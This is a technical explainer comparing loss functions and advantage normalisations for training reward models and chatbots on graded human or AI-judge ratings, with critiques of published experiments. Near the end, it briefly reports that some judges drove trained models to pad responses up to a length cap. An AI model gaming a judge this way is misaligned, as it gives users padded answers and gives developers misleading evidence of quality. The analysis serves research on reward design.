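| Loss | Gap of −3 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaled by 3 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
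| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Ordinal, top level starting at 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Only the soft label sets a finite target for this pair. Its pull is $p - \sigma(\Delta)$, the labelled chance of winning minus the predicted chance. The pull is zero at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, where the predicted chance equals the labelled 95 percent. At a gap of 4, the model predicts a 98 percent chance, so the loss pulls the gap back down. The other losses in the table label the win as certain, and no finite gap makes the predicted chance 100 percent, so their pull shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. With a margin of 3, the margin loss still has a pull of 0.5 at a gap of 3, so it keeps widening the gap beyond the margin.

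Regression has finite targets, since ratings of 5 and 1 imply a gap of 4. Ordinal regression also has them for every level except the highest and lowest. If "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 2.5, the target is the midpoint, 2, and the pull at a gap of 4 is −0.74. The top level has no upper boundary, so its loss equals a margin loss with $m$ set to the level's lower boundary.

Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss because it can be high even when the model has the order right. At a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, it is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. They worry that this could move the model away from correct predictions. Training on the pair widens a gap that already has the right sign, so any harm would have to come through other pairs. The gradients of the two losses differ more when the model gets the order badly wrong. The margin loss's gradient with respect to the gap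 can't exceed 1 in size, however strong the preference is, while the scaled loss's can approach the margin, which is 3 here.

### Meta adds a margin and then removes it

For *Llama 2*, Meta's human annotators compared more than a million pairs of responses and graded each preference on four levels. Meta trained three versions of a reward model for helpfulness, one without margins, one with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and one with large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often each model agreed with people on test pairs.

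| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The model in the first row was trained only on which response won, yet it agreed with people far more often about strong preferences than weak ones. If the human grades of preference strength were unrelated to the true difference, its accuracy should have been about the same at every level. The grades therefore contained information, but adding it to the loss raised average accuracy by only half a point.

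Margins also pushed the rewards towards two clusters, more strongly when the margins were large. This happens because the margin loss keeps widening gaps between rewards that the plain loss would leave almost unchanged. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but reports no figures. The improvements may have diminished because a model can infer preference strength by combining binary labels from enough pairs. Meta still used the grades to select data, training only on pairs that annotators marked "significantly better" or "better". This amounts to a scaled loss with a weight of 1 for those two grades and 0 for the other two. Liu and colleagues criticize discarding the other pairs as a waste of labels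 that people had spent time producing.

### HelpSteer2: ratings and strengths from the same people

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, could compare the losses more directly because their annotators graded the same responses in two ways. The annotators, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose one of six preference strengths, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

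The preference strengths correlated at 0.90 with the differences between helpfulness ratings. That may be somewhat inflated, because the same people gave both grades in one sitting and may have wanted them to agree. Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. A margin calculated from the ratings would be zero for these pairs.

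Annotators found it hard to agree on the strength of a preference, and weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and removed pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. They take this as a sign of good reliability, but selecting annotations that agree raises kappa whether or not the annotations are right. After also removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, they had 6,766 pairs for training.

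Llama 3.1 70B was trained with each loss, starting either from the ordinary chatbot or from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench.

| Loss | Starting from the chatbot | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0 percent. The scaled loss did best both times, but the gaps are small, and each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues also reported the best RewardBench score among several saved versions of each model, so the same benchmark was used to choose the versions and to score them. The results modestly support the scaled loss but don't support the idea that a margin always helps.

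Wang and colleagues also converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and, starting from the regression model, trained on those pairs with the scaled loss. The resulting model scored 92.9 percent, compared with 93.7 percent when they used preferences that people had stated directly. The regression model had already learned from the same ratings, so it unsurprisingly gained nothing from seeing them again as pairs. The experiment supports collecting both kinds of label, but it doesn't show how well margins from ratings work on their own.

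Regression also produces rewards that a developer can interpret. HelpSteer2 records helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, and a regression model's predictions mostly stay in that range. The best Bradley–Terry model's rewards for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one, so a cut score would be meaningless on that scale.

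### Learning the boundaries from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression by training reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. Both datasets contain human preferences on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, where 0 is a tie. The team evaluated the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences without being influenced by style.

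The table compares their most successful version, whose boundaries are symmetric around zero, with the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses.

| Training data and model | Ordinal, RewardBench | Best other loss, RewardBench | Ordinal, RM-Bench | Best other loss, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) |
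| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) |

The ordinal loss beat all three in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Averaged over the six rows, it led the scaled loss by just under 2 points on RewardBench and the margin loss by 1 point on RM-Bench. These comparisons don't include the plain loss, so they don't show how much any method gained from using preference strength.

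Some of the differences are probably luck, because Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model only once, all with the same random seed. On HelpSteer2, the soft label had the lowest RewardBench score of all the losses with Mistral (69.4 percent) and the highest with Zephyr (80.7 percent), even though Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral and should behave similarly.

A version with separately learned boundaries for positive and negative preferences supports the same conclusion. It adds only three parameters to a model with at least 7 billion, but its average RewardBench score was 3.4 points lower than the symmetric version's. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. That may be true, but three extra parameters seem unlikely to lower the score that much through overfitting.

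They also tried an *all-threshold* loss, which adds a penalty for each boundary when the reward gap is on the wrong side of it. On average it did about as well as the margin loss on RewardBench and worse on RM-Bench. However, the formula printed in the paper gives the same penalties for a tie as for a slight preference for the first response. If the code has the same error, these results are not a fair test of the loss.

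### Why the boundaries need a penalty

Ordinal regression can lower its loss by scaling up its rewards and boundaries, without learning anything new. Suppose a level covers reward gaps from 1 to 2, and a pair in that level has a gap of 1.5. The model gives the level a probability of $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-0.5)$, or 24 percent. Multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by 10 raises this to 99 percent, although the order of the responses and the relative positions of the gaps between the boundaries stay the same.

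Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls within the correct level, scaling up the rewards and boundaries together always lowers the loss, so there is no best finite solution. Real labels are too inconsistent for most models to fit perfectly, but a large model can come close by memorizing its training data. They therefore added a penalty, $\lambda \sum \zeta_k^2$, to keep the boundaries small. Without it, the boundaries and rewards kept growing during training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, they settled, and the rewards for new responses mostly stayed between −2 and 2.

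The plain loss has the same weakness. Once every pair is in the right order, multiplying all the rewards by 10 lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues penalized only the boundaries, so their penalty can't be applied to the plain loss, which has no boundaries.

### Does the size of errors fall by 87 percent?

This difference matters for one of the paper's main results. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with the ordinal and plain losses, then compared the models on the RewardBench pairs that each got wrong. The average gap in favour of the wrong response fell from 3.827 with the plain loss to 0.501 with the ordinal loss, an 87 percent reduction.

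Those gaps are in each model's own reward units, so dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would make the average errors equal without changing any rankings. The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one. That ratio of 8 is close to the ratio between the averages, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the units.

The plain model's scale can still cause problems. If the gaps are read as log-odds, a gap of 3.8 means that the model assigns a 98 percent probability to the wrong answer, while a gap of 0.5 means 62 percent. A developer who uses rewards as probabilities, or feeds them into reinforcement learning without rescaling, would have reason to prefer the ordinal model. Showing that the ordinal model's mistakes are confined to close calls would require comparing the gaps on wrong pairs with those on right pairs within each model.

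The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the units, fell from 433 to 282, or 35 percent. This is better evidence for the ordinal loss, although it comes from one training run of each model.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

RewardBench and RM-Bench test only whether the better response gets the higher reward, so they can't show whether a model has learned how much better that response is. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs by predicting the human grade from the reward gap. For the other losses, they fitted the boundaries between grades to the training pairs after training. The last row is calculated from the share of each grade that Wang and colleagues report for the HelpSteer2 preference data.

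| Method | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, boundaries learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin, boundaries added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, boundaries added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled, boundaries added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Predicting a tie every time | about 22% | about 55% |

The ordinal model learned something about strength, but the other three did worse than always predicting a tie, which suggests a problem with the added boundaries. On the training pairs, the margin model's predictions were within one level 77.8 percent of the time. Models tend to produce larger gaps for pairs they have seen, so boundaries fitted to those pairs won't suit new ones.

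Overfitting makes this problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that training their Bradley–Terry models for more than one pass through the data harmed them, and these models were trained for five. Fitting the boundaries to pairs left out of training would be a fairer test. Without that test, the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that boundaries must be learned together with the rewards.

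### The noise tests

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the ordinal model on deliberately corrupted labels. One kind of corruption moved a label up or down one level at random, and the other replaced it with a random level. The table shows RewardBench scores. The score without corruption was 84.3 percent.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
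| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Randomly moving labels up or down by one level did little harm, even when it affected all of them. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise "systematic" and suggest that the boundaries absorb the annotators' biases, but random movements in both directions contain no consistent bias to absorb. The movements also couldn't reverse a preference, since a slight preference could only become a tie or a stronger preference. The test shows that the model tolerates imprecise grades, but not how it would perform with a judge that always exaggerates or one that favours whichever response comes first.

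The best score in that column came from the most corrupted labels, 3.8 points above the score with 75 percent corruption. Since extra noise shouldn't help, this is another sign that scores can vary by several points from run to run. Many of the differences between losses in the main comparison are no larger than that.

### Soft labels when the probabilities are right

Liu and colleagues had earlier argued on theoretical grounds for graded labels, assuming that the grades are right on average. They tested this argument on 80,000 pairs with the soft-label loss. For each pair, they used a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, to estimate the probability that one response was better, then used that probability to draw labels of different precision at random, as in the earlier example with ties.

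They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B five times on each kind of label. These are the average RewardBench accuracies.

| Label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie as a third level. On new pairs from the same dataset as the training data, all four kinds of label gave between 93 and 94 percent accuracy.

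This experiment comes closest to training on AI ratings because its labels came from an AI model, but it differs from ordinary practice in two ways. Liu and colleagues generated the labels to be right on average, which a real judge's grades may not be. Their binary labels were also noisier than most, because they deliberately chose the lower-rated response in some cases, while a developer who binarizes ratings normally picks the higher-rated one every time. Part of the advantage of graded labels may come from avoiding that noise.

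Another experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 pairs. Llama's accuracy was 76.6 percent without ties and 77.5 percent when three quarters of the pairs were ties. Gemma's was highest when one quarter were ties, at 84.9 percent compared with 83.2 percent without ties. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the share of ties, but ties evidently contain usable information. When all the pairs were ties, both models did no better than guessing, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

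### Rewards as a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps binary labels but trains the reward model to output a probability for each possible rating instead of a single number. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating. In the earlier example of judge probabilities, response F outscored E 53 percent of the time, so the loss for "F beat E" would be 0.64.

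A wide distribution can signal that the model is unsure. But the loss falls as the chosen response moves towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if both are good, so the ratings have no fixed meaning until the developer adds other information. The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to concentrate each response's probability in the matching part of the scale.

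With Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The paper leaves RewardBench out of its preferred average because some models may have seen that benchmark's questions in training. All four benchmarks test whether a model ranks responses in the right order, and quality labels seem to have little effect on that. The labels' main benefit should be a reward that a developer can compare with a cut score.

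### What a strict or compressed judge would do to each loss

Meta's and HelpSteer's grades came from people, and Liu and colleagues simulated theirs. None of these experiments compares the losses on ratings from a prompted AI judge. The formulas still show how such a judge's faults would affect each loss, if the developer calculates preference strength by subtracting one rating from the other.

| Loss | Every rating is one point lower | Every margin is half as large | Two unequal responses get the same rating |
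|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No effect | No effect | The pair drops out |
| Margin | No effect | Less pressure to widen gaps | The pair drops out |
| Scaled | No effect | The pair counts half as much | The pair drops out |
| Soft label | No effect | Smaller target gap | The model learns that they are equal |
| Regression | Lower rewards | Smaller target gap | The model learns that they are equal |
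| Ordinal | No effect | The boundaries can adjust | The model learns that they are nearly equal |

The first column assumes that no rating reaches the bottom of the scale. If some do, severity shrinks the margins too.

A judge's severity matters most when the reward model is trained by regression on the ratings. When one judge rates everything, its severity lowers all the rewards alike and leaves their order intact. But if a strict judge rated the coding answers and a lenient one rated the essays, the reward model would learn to give coding answers lower rewards. This would distort any cut score applied across prompts, although it does little harm when training compares responses to the same prompt.

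Compression is also easier to handle with one judge. Halving every margin halves the scaled loss for every pair, which has about the same effect as lowering the learning rate. With several judges, those that spread their ratings more widely have more influence. Under the scaled loss, judge X's margin of 4 for A over D would count twice as much as judge Y's margin of 2. Under the margin loss, when the reward gap is 4, X's label would have a pull of 0.50 and Y's a pull of 0.12. Ordinal regression could adjust to both judges only if each had its own boundaries, but Afsharrad and colleagues fitted one shared set.

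Ties caused by compressed ratings can mislead the losses that train on ties. Judge Q, the imaginary judge that gave half of its responses a 5, would give two randomly chosen responses the same rating 39 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the reference ratings. The plain loss would just leave out the tied pairs. A soft label of 0.5 would push their rewards together, with a pull of −0.23 at a gap of 1. Ordinal regression would pull harder at the same gap, at −0.44 if ties cover gaps from −0.5 to 0.5. Using the mean rating under the judge's probabilities would avoid many of these false ties.

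Uneven compression is harder to correct. A large difference in quality between a 4 and a 5 and a small one between a 2 and a 3 both produce a margin of 1, so boundaries on the margins can't separate them. The developer could separate them by fitting the graded response model to the ratings, with the reward as latent quality and separate boundaries for each judge. That would also correct for differences in the judges' severity, provided the judges rated some of the same responses.

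A simpler option is to use the confirmation rates from the earlier test of margins as soft labels. If people confirm 86 percent of the winners with a 3-point margin, those pairs get a label of 0.86, regardless of what a point means on the judge's scale. The developer would need to measure these rates separately for each version of each judge.

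## Training a model directly on graded ratings

Developers can also train a chatbot without building a separate reward model. They can add grades to direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used to train Zephyr, or use the judge's rating as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In DPO, the chatbot doubles as its own reward model. Before training, the developer saves a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*. The *implied reward* of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

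$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the chatbot and the frozen copy assign to the response, and β sets the unit. DPO applies the plain Bradley–Terry loss to the implied reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, $\hat\Delta$. If β is 0.1, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's widens the gap by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14.

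### An offset that grows with the margin

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the implied gap, as Meta's margin loss does for a reward model. If $m$ is the difference between the two responses' scores, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\hat\Delta - \alpha f(m)).$$

The experiments mostly used the logarithm for $f$, with α = 1. At the start of training, when every implied gap is 0, the pull on a pair is $\sigma(\log m) = m/(1+m)$, whereas plain DPO has a pull of 0.5 on every pair. With the offset, the pull is 0.5 for a margin of 1, 0.8 for a margin of 4 and 0.01 for a margin of 0.01, so it discounts near-ties more than it boosts clear wins.

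The offset worked well when a sentiment classifier supplied exact scores for film reviews, but the evidence from graded ratings is weaker. Amini and colleagues used people's ratings on a seven-point scale to train an offset model to summarize Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries with a DPO model's. The offset model won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 percent is clearly above half.

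In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an offset proportional to the rating margin, using GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. With this offset, the developer has to choose how much implied reward one rating point is worth. The table shows how Zephyr's starting model performed on AlpacaEval after training with different values.

| Implied reward per rating point | Win rate |
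|---|---|
| No training | 15.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 23.4% |
| 4 | 17.8% |
| 10 | 16.0% |
| 12.5 | 15.2% |

(The paper gives the opponent as the starting model, but that model would score 50 percent against itself, so the opponent was probably GPT-4.)

With an offset of 0.1 per point, the method is close to plain DPO, and it left the model worse than it was before training. This suggests that the shared training settings suited DPO poorly. Viano and colleagues tuned the offset on this benchmark but gave DPO a standard β and the same learning rate, so their comparisons probably overstate the offset's benefit. Across three models and two benchmarks, the offset method had the highest win rate in three of six cases.

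The best exchange rate also varies, and for a smaller model, SmolLM2 1.7B, it was 20 times as high. A high rate is risky when the ratings are wrong. When the researchers swapped the two scores in up to 30 percent of the pairs, a Llama model trained at a rate of 4 per point quickly got worse, while one trained at 1 per point hardly changed.

### Matching the judge's gap

Training with an offset, like training with the margin loss, never stops widening the gap. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a target of $\eta m$ for the gap, where $\eta$ is the exchange rate, and penalizes the distance from it. One version uses the squared error, $\tfrac12(\hat\Delta - \eta m)^2$. The other applies the soft-label loss from the previous section to the implied gap, with $p = \sigma(\eta m)$.

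If η is 1, ratings of 5 and 2 give a target of 3 in both versions, and $p$ is 0.95. DPO is the limiting case in which every pair has an infinite target. The squared-error version favours large margins more than the soft-label version does. When the implied gap is 0, the squared-error pull is 3 on the pair rated 5 and 2 and 1 on a pair with a margin of 1, while the soft-label pulls are 0.45 and 0.23.

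Sun and colleagues at Nvidia trained two Llama 3 models on 120,000 prompts. A large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, scored the responses and later evaluated the trained models. The table shows how often each model beat its starting version on AlpacaEval's prompts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, winner only | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Soft label, two responses | 72.8% | 80.9% |
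| Soft label, four responses | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Squared error, two responses | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| Squared error, four responses | 63.8% | 73.4% |

Keeping the margin made no clear difference with soft labels, and the squared error did much worse. This is strong evidence against a large gain from margins, because the conditions favoured them. The same reward model produced the scores and set the standard for the test, so relative to this test the scores had none of the judge problems described earlier. Sun and colleagues also tuned each method. Scoring fresh responses during training helped more than margins did, raising the soft-label results to 77.9 and 85.5 percent.

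Viano and colleagues also combined the two kinds of information by adding a squared-error term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta) + \frac{(m - \hat\Delta)^2}{2V}.$$

A larger $V$ means less trust in the ratings. Pairs without ratings can still contribute through the first term. On Mistral 7B, this loss outperformed DPO even when half the ratings were missing.

### Several rated responses at once

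UltraFeedback has four rated responses per prompt, and Zephyr's recipe discards two of them. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, keep all four by turning the ratings $y_i$ into shares that sum to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{y_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/\alpha}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_i q_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

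Responses K, L, M and N from the UltraFeedback example had overall scores of 7, 7, 8 and 3. With α = 1, their shares are 21, 21, 57 and 0.4 percent. Training adjusts the implied rewards until they produce the same shares. Lowering every rating by a point doesn't change the shares, because they depend only on the differences between ratings. As α approaches 0, M's share approaches 100 percent, and the loss uses only the fact that M was rated highest. With two responses, the loss in this limit is the same as DPO's.

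A second method, NCA, also uses these shares. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected one falls faster. NCA scores each response separately, which in practice kept the best response from becoming less likely.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr's starting model on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and people compared the results with ordinary DPO.

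| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| Shares, four responses | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA, four responses | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

With only two responses, the shares method scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7 percent on AlpacaEval, almost the same as DPO, so the grades added little until there were more responses to grade. People liked the binary model trained on three pairs about as much as either graded model. The gain from four responses may not generalize, since Sun and colleagues found no such gain.

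### The judge's rating as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new responses during training and a judge rates them. In one setup from *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), Qwen3-14B rates each response from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to 0–1, becomes the reward.

That setup uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for this purpose. For each prompt, the chatbot writes a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward μ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

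$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

The result is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 |
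| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −1, −1, −1, 3 |

The first group gives no learning signal, even if all four responses are good. The other two give identical signals, so the margin between ratings is lost even though the labels were not binarized. Whenever a group contains only two different ratings, GRPO produces the same signal as it would from pass/fail labels.

GRPO preserves the relative spacing of ratings when a group contains three or more different values. Judge X's ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 1 for responses A to D become advantages of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Judge Y's ratings of 3, 2, 2 and 1 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. X's ratings reinforce B and C, while Y's give them no reinforcement, even though both judges rank the responses in the same order. GRPO removes a constant difference in severity and a uniform compression of the scale, but not differences in relative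 spacing.

Compression also causes more groups to tie. If four responses were a random draw from the earlier imaginary set, judge Q would give them all the same rating 7.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for the reference ratings. Responses by one chatbot to one prompt are usually more alike than a random draw, so ties should be more common in practice.

### Keeping the size of the differences

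Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") omits the division, so the advantages in the 1, 1, 1, 5 group are four times those in the 4, 4, 4, 5 group. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average of the *other* responses' ratings, so the best response in the 1, 1, 1, 5 group gets an advantage of 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 3. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two methods differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 for groups of four.

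Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If a reward model gives four nearly equal responses 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03, GRPO gives the differences the same weight as those between 1, 2, 3 and 4. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in the training update, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division on Llama 3.1 8B with scores from a reward model. Omitting the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and its creative writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. Omitting it made little difference in mathematics, where answers were either right or wrong.

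*AlphaBet* (2026) shows more directly that the division can remove useful information. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme, but its top choice was correct about as often as without it. Like binary labels, the division preserved order better than magnitude.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more relative weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or fail, but evenly split prompts still count most. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update from pass-or-fail rewards is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. Other things equal, with the division a group with seven passes and one failure therefore counts 66 percent as much as an even split, compared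 with 44 percent without it. Critics usually say the division gives such lopsided prompts too much weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates the effect by saying that they get larger advantages than evenly split ones.

Omitting the division by the standard deviation can also hurt training. *GDPO* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5 1.5B to use software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent without the division. Accuracy was about the same. When rewards from several sources are combined without rescaling, their units affect training.

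A developer may also want some prompts to count more than others, such as a question about a drug dosage more than a request for a limerick. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 10 has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which also grows tenfold. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) avoids this by applying its prompt weights after the division.

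### One overall rating or many yes-or-no items

A judge can also answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response earns a question's weight by having a desirable property or avoiding an undesirable one, and the reward is the total earned divided by the sum of all the weights.

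Such a sum can be finer than a five-point rating, even though each item is binary. Eight equally weighted items give nine possible totals, and unequal weights can give more for the same number of items. For example, three items with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 can produce totals of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2. A five-point rating is equivalent to four yes-or-no answers: whether the response deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. Binary scoring loses information when it uses too few thresholds, so several binary items can preserve information that a single pass-or-fail label discards.

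Four responses that would all get a 4 might satisfy 5, 6, 6 and 7 of the eight items, and GRPO can learn from those differences. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists as a design requirement that rewards should vary whenever responses differ in quality and that partial credit shouldn't be reduced to a binary result.

Finer totals are not necessarily more accurate. If a judge gets each of eight items wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, the total's error has a standard deviation of about 0.85 items. A one-item lead could easily be a mistake, and GRPO would magnify it. Scoring by items also doesn't preserve the size of a lead if the totals are then divided by their standard deviation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does this with weighted yes-or-no items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with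 scoring criteria written by doctors. Totals of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65 therefore give the same advantages as 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The most successful reward was a single overall rating from 1 to 10, given by a judge that had the list of items in its prompt. It did better than a plain overall rating and, overall, better than a weighted sum of the items. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions, and every row uses a single overall rating.

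| What the judge received besides the prompt and response | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Items written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Items written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Items written by people | 34.8% |

These results support giving the judge better anchors, but they don't show that a sum of binary answers makes a better reward. HealthBench also favours the item lists, because it scores responses with similar lists. Training on overall ratings made with item lists still beat training on plain ratings on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 percent in relative terms.

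The choice of judge affects training results even when the items stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B with five different judges, each giving an overall rating with the items in view. The trained models scored between 29.6 and 33.9 percent on HealthBench, up from 25.7 percent before training. Differences in the judges' severity are unlikely to explain this range, because GRPO removes constant differences between their ratings. The judges may have ordered or spaced the responses differently, and some encouraged padding. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97 percent of responses reached a cap of about 4,000 characters, up from 4 percent.

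Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 30.7 percent, below the 33.8 percent from DeepSeek alone. The score rose to 34.7 percent when the researchers ignored the about 5 percent of responses on which the two judges differed by more than 30 percent of the scale. To ignore a response, they replaced its reward with the average reward of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero.

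Liu, Harrington and colleagues also replaced whole-number ratings with the mean under the judge's token probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident judge. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, this alone scored 33.0 percent, again slightly below DeepSeek by itself. Their best run that both used mean ratings and ignored disagreements reached 36.4 percent. The means may not have helped alone because they break ties with very small differences, which GRPO then enlarges when it divides by the standard deviation. Training with the same means but without that division would test this explanation.
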